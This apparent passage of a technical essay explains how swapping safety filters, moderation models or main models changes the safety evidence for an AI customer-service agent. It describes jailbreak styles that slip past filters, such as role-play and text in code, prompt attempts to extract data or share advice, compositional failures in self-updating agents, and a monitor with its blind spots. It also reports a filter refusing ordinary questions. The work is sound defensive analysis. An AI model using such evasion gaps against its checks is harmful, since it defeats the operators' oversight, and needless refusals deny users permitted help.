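| Share of harmful requests that get past both input filters | Lapses | Holds | Lapses | Recalculate |
| Reply check's error rates | Mostly holds | Lapses | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Share of conversations with a harmful reply | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Product blocks a message if the filter gives no verdict | Lapses | Holds | Probably holds | Holds |
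| Refund limit enforced by a program | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Lapsed evidence describes the old system, though the claim may still be true of the new one. A new main model affects the reply check because the shop tested that check on the old model's replies, and the new model may phrase bad advice differently. The new model doesn't affect the input filter, which reads one customer message at a time. After changing a threshold, the shop can recalculate the error rates if it kept the scores. It should then confirm the result on new items, because a threshold chosen to do well on the old ones will look better than it is.

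### A better filter that makes the system worse

Suppose the shop replaces filter A with filter B, which misses fewer harmful requests, and keeps the second filter. Out of 10,000 harmful requests:

| | With filter A | With filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first filter | 500 (5%) | 300 (3%) |
| Of those, caught by the second filter | 400 (80%) | 60 (20%) |
| Got past both | 100 (1%) | 240 (2.4%) |

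The better filter more than doubles the number of harmful requests that get through, and the shop's claim of at most 2% is now false. If the first filter misses a share m of harmful requests and the second catches a share c of those, the share that gets past both is

m × (1 − c)

For filter B to match filter A, the second filter would have to catch at least two-thirds of what B misses.

A replacement filter could easily miss fewer requests than the old one and still make the whole system less safe. Suppose the shop's second filter recognises every request disguised as role-play but can't read text in code, such as words with numbers in place of letters. Of the 500 requests that A missed, 400 were role-play and 100 were in code. B's supplier worked hard on role-play, so B misses only 60 of those, but it misses 240 in code. Replacing A with B therefore raises the number of requests that get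 past both filters from 100 to 240.

If the suppliers' other terms are the same, B's contract refines A's, so the theory of contracts correctly allows the swap. A's contract guaranteed a miss rate of at most 5%. Because the second filter might have caught none of those misses, the shop could conclude from that contract only that at most 5% would get past both filters. With B's contract, it can conclude that at most 3% will. The guaranteed limit improved even though the actual rate got worse. The shop had based its claim of 2% on its own test of the pair, and neither supplier had promised that rate.

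Some standard arguments in safety cases would not reveal the problem. One that Lee and colleagues list is the barrier argument, in which a system has several independent safeguards, so one can fail without causing harm. The shop could leave this argument unchanged after the swap, even though B and the second filter fail together far more often. In another of their examples, an updated model is judged safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as predecessors that companies have used safely for over a year. Filter B would pass that test, though Lee and colleagues warn that such reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour.

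### Replacement without notice

The shop knows that it has replaced filter A, but a customer of a hosted service may not know about a replacement, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. Using OpenAI's dated model name avoids this, but the code samples in OpenAI's guide use "latest", so a developer who copies them will get every update.

Google's Model Armor service has let customers choose a filter version since May 25, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* explains that a customer can name a version, such as v3, or use a label such as "Stable" or "Latest" that moves to a newer version from time to time. A customer who chooses nothing gets "Stable". When a new version becomes stable, Google keeps the old one available for 90 days and then retires it. Google will retire v1 and v2 on December 17,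 2026.

After the retirement date, Google will use the stable version to handle requests that still specify a retired one, so customers whose settings specify v1 will get results from a different filter. Google warns customers in advance, and each response includes the version that produced it, so customers who log this field can see the change. In Seoul, the "Stable" label still referred to v1 after it had changed to v3 in most other regions.

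A filter may change while its version number stays the same. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* shows that v3 was released on May 25 and that its filter for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content was upgraded on July 20. It also shows that v4 was released on September 18 and that its detection of jailbreaks and prompt injections improved on November 12. Neither version was stable when Google changed it, and the history shows no change to v3 since it became stable. An integrator that wants a fixed filter should therefore wait until a version is stable before naming it.

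| Service | What the customer can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Model Armor | A numbered version, until it retires | Recent versions before they become stable; the filters for sensitive data and malicious links, which have no versions |
| OpenAI's moderation service | A dated model | The model behind "latest" |
| Mistral's moderation service | A dated model | Which dated models Mistral supports |
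| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | A numbered snapshot of the guardrail | The models that Amazon runs underneath |

Snapshots of an Amazon guardrail could give customers a false sense of security. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* tells customers to create one when they are satisfied with their configuration. But AWS updates the underlying models automatically, so the snapshot apparently preserves the customer's settings but not the classifier that applies them.

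Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* names the current model, mistral-moderation-2603, and lets customers specify a different one. Mistral warns, as OpenAI does, that policies based on scores may need recalibration when the model improves. Its sample responses include the model's name for a blocked request but not for an allowed one. Customers should therefore log the model they requested, so that they can investigate a harmful request that was wrongly allowed. They also can't count on a dated model remaining available, since Mistral has deprecated the guardrail setting that used its November 2024 model and tells customers to move to the newer one.

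A developer's complaint about OpenAI's service illustrates why thresholds need recalibrating. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork describes a product that checked a few thousand items a day. The older moderation model flagged about 10 of them, with thresholds set to make it less sensitive. In a test, the new model flagged about 1,000, and raising the thresholds didn't solve the problem. The old model may have missed a lot, but the developer's staff would still have had about 100 times as many flags to deal with.

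Customers have also reported unannounced changes. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, reported that Microsoft's Azure filter had blocked a prompt asking a model to convert an incident report into structured data. In July 2025 the filter blocked it about 60% of the time, for suspected self-harm. A few weeks later the same prompt passed every time, with the same model and settings. A volunteer moderator, who didn't speak for Microsoft, replied that there was no public list of changes to the filter. Jaehyung Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported that Azure had blocked a Korean request for technology news as highly violent and later let it through as low severity. Microsoft's support staff resolved the case by supplying filter settings, but didn't say in their published summary whether the filter had changed.

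Neither report proves that Microsoft updated anything. If it did, each update probably removed a false alarm, since the requests look harmless. But the customers had no way to tell whether the filter had improved or weakened, and any error rates they had measured earlier might no longer have applied.

### Changing the main model behind fixed checks

Evidence about rules enforced in code should still hold when the main model is replaced. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, tested this with an agent that writes investment briefings about 25 Korean companies. The software around the model, called a harness, controls which facts the model may use and checks its answer against a contract. For example, the answer must not tell the reader to buy or sell, or reveal internal identifiers. If the model's output is invalid, the harness replaces it with an answer built from templates.

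Ahn and Kim ran 30 questions three times on each of three models from 2025, for a total of 270 runs. The checks that the harness controls passed in all 270. They cover leaks of internal data, advice to buy or sell, links to sources, follow-up questions and the record of how the harness assembled the answer. The parts that depend on the model's writing varied. Answers cited the facts that the harness had selected in 252 runs and had the required structure in 250. The three models also differed by more than chance would explain:

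| Main model | Valid output at the first attempt | Passed every check in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 of 90 | 62 of 90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89 of 90 | 77 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 of 90 | 59 of 90 |

The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, partly because the harness writes the follow-up questions, so no model could have spoiled them. Also, none of the 30 questions was designed to trick the model.

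A second experiment is more convincing. Ahn and Kim kept one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and changed only how they enforced the rules. Each version of the agent had 120 runs, of which 30 tried to get the model to recommend a share or reveal internal data:

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 120 of 120 |
| Separate filter that can redact or refuse | 0 | 88 of 120 |
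| Harness | 0 | 120 of 120 |

With the rules only in the prompt, all 30 attempts succeeded. The separate filter stopped all 30, but it refused to answer 28 of those questions and four ordinary ones. The harness could give a safe answer instead of refusing. The filter was a simple program standing in for commercial guardrails, so these figures are weak evidence of how a product such as Llama Guard would have performed.

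The researchers also tested whether the harness could detect failures. They made seven copies of one valid case, each with a different fault, such as a missing source link or the wrong company. The harness caught all seven, and in each case the check for the broken rule found the fault. The study tested only rules that a program can check and took the selected facts as given, so it doesn't show that the briefings were right.

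The study supports the bottom row of the first table. If a program enforces the refund limit on every call, the shop can change its main model and keep its evidence about the limit, but it would still have to test the new model's answers.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

Contracts enforced in code protect only what somebody has written into them. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools as they work. In its example, members of an authorised group can use any bank account the agent knows about. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

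To find failures that appear only when two updates are combined, the researchers ran each task four times: with neither update, with each alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent did something unsafe with both updates, was safe in the other three runs, and could still do its task with either update alone.

| Benchmark | Pairs that were safe separately | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
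| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| Total | 1,411 | 43 (3.0%) |

They also found 18 failures among 716 sets of three updates in which each update and each pair had been safe, so testing all pairs would have missed these failures.

The rates don't show how common the problem is in real products, and Zhang and colleagues don't present them that way. All the AgentDojo tasks were variants of one request to calculate a refund, with a single memory update and a single new tool. The main model was always Qwen3-32B. But nobody was attacking the agent, and an attacker could deliberately look for dangerous combinations.

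Zhang and colleagues then built a monitor that keeps a map of which memories, instructions, skills and tools might affect one another. When an update arrives, the monitor looks for new combinations only among items close to it on the map, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. When every item in a listed combination becomes active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. Here it is beside three alternatives:

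| Method | Failures left, out of 43 | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 | 80–140 seconds |
| Retest the whole agent after each update (SHE) | 12 | 77–138 seconds |
| Retest only the behaviour an update is likely to affect (HarnessLens) | 14 | 17–34 seconds |
| The new monitor | 3 | 20–33 seconds |

The monitor checked between a fifth and a third of actions and stopped 40 of the 43 failures. But it judged whether an action was unsafe by the same criterion that the benchmark used for scoring. A real product doesn't have that criterion available, so the result mainly shows that the monitor checked at the right times. The result for SHE is more useful to an integrator. Retesting the whole agent still left 12 failures, because a test can reveal only the combinations that occur in it.

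The two studies are compatible. Ahn and Kim's checks examine the answer just before it reaches the reader, so it doesn't matter which model wrote it. A similar check at the bank, "Bob may not use this account", would have stopped him regardless of earlier updates. But someone would have had to think of that rule, and the tests of each update gave no reason to. Code can preserve a rule through any number of replacements, but someone has to write the rule first. A rule was also missing for the two filters, since no contract covered how many requests in code they would both miss.

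### A procedure for replacing a filter

The shop should start by reading the two contracts, because this takes little time. It needs to compare their error rates, harm categories, length limits and behaviour after an error. If the new contract doesn't refine the old one, the shop can still go ahead, but someone has to decide whether the difference matters.

Next it can replay logged messages through both filters and have people read only those on which the verdicts differ, perhaps 400 of 50,000. Replay is good for finding new false alarms and setting the threshold, because nearly all the logged messages are safe. It shows little about misses, because the log might contain only 50 harmful messages, and a filter with a 5% miss rate would miss two or three of them. The reviewers also never see a message that both filters let through. Replay works less well for a new main model, because a customer's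 second message was a response to what the old model wrote.

The third step is to test both input filters together on harmful requests. The shop could send 850 and accept the new pair if no more than ten get past both filters, which would show with 95% confidence that the pair lets through less than 2% of such requests. A pair that lets 1% through has about a three-in-four chance of passing, while the pair with filter B, which lets 2.4% through, has about a 1% chance.

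Lee and colleagues' pattern for systems that keep changing uses a looser standard, that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting evidence includes a formal change procedure, a record of approvals, safety measurements that stay within preset limits, and a comparison that finds no statistically significant decline from the previous version. That comparison is weak if the test is small. With 300 harmful requests, about three would get through with filter A and seven with filter B, a difference that could easily be chance, so the shop would approve the swap. Their pattern for comparing an AI system with an existing one has a better rule. It sets in advance how much worse the new system may be and requires confidence that the system stays within that margin.

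The shop should also test the complete agent and repeat its earlier checks for failures, such as disconnecting the filter.

The new filter can then run in shadow mode, where it receives live messages and the shop records its verdicts without acting on them. This exposes delays and errors under real traffic, and combinations that nobody thought to test. It doesn't show how attackers will adapt to the new filter, because they are still facing filter A. After a few weeks, the shop can switch a small share of its customers to the new filter and keep the old one ready as a fallback. With a hosted service, the shop has to finish the switch before the provider retires the old version.

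Finally, the shop needs to decide in advance which events will start a new test:

| Event | What to retest |
|---|---|
| A response reports a new filter version | Stored prompts, then both input filters together |
| A stored prompt gets a different verdict | The same |
| The share of blocked messages leaves its usual range | A sample of recent messages |
| The main model changes | The reply check and the complete agent |
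| The agent gets a new tool, instruction or source of memory | Every action that it could affect |
| Someone publishes a new attack | Both filters, on variations of the attack |
| A supplier announces a retirement date | The replacement, using the whole procedure |

The stored prompts are meant to detect silent updates. If an update changes the verdict on 1% of messages, a random sample of 299 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Some verdicts vary without any update, as Donoher's did, so the shop should run borderline prompts several times. If a filter normally blocks a prompt 60% of the time, it would let that prompt through five times in a row by chance only about 1% of the time.

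### The cost of retesting

A buyer could object that this procedure removes the main benefit of certified components, which is being able to exchange them without retesting the whole product. The number of combinations also grows quickly. According to a formula by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with ten memories, ten instructions and ten tools has 1,300 combinations of items from two or three of these groups, and one more tool adds 120. A buyer who wanted to try five input filters with five second filters and four main models would have 100 combinations to test.

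But the shop has to test only the combination it intends to use. Certificates and contracts can reduce a long list of products to two or three candidates, and only those need a joint test. As the first table shows, a new filter leaves the evidence about refunds intact, which reduces the work further. At the price Waibl and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard, sending 850 requests through two filters would cost less than a dollar. The main expense is writing and labelling the requests. The shop can use them for several swaps, though the supplier of a hosted filter will have seen them after the first swap.

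This reply is weaker for small companies, which may have nobody who can write 850 realistic harmful requests. They could claim only what the contracts guarantee. The shop could claim that at most 5% of harmful requests get past both filters with filter A, and at most 3% with filter B. It could then switch to B without a joint test, and the claim would still be true even though more requests got through.
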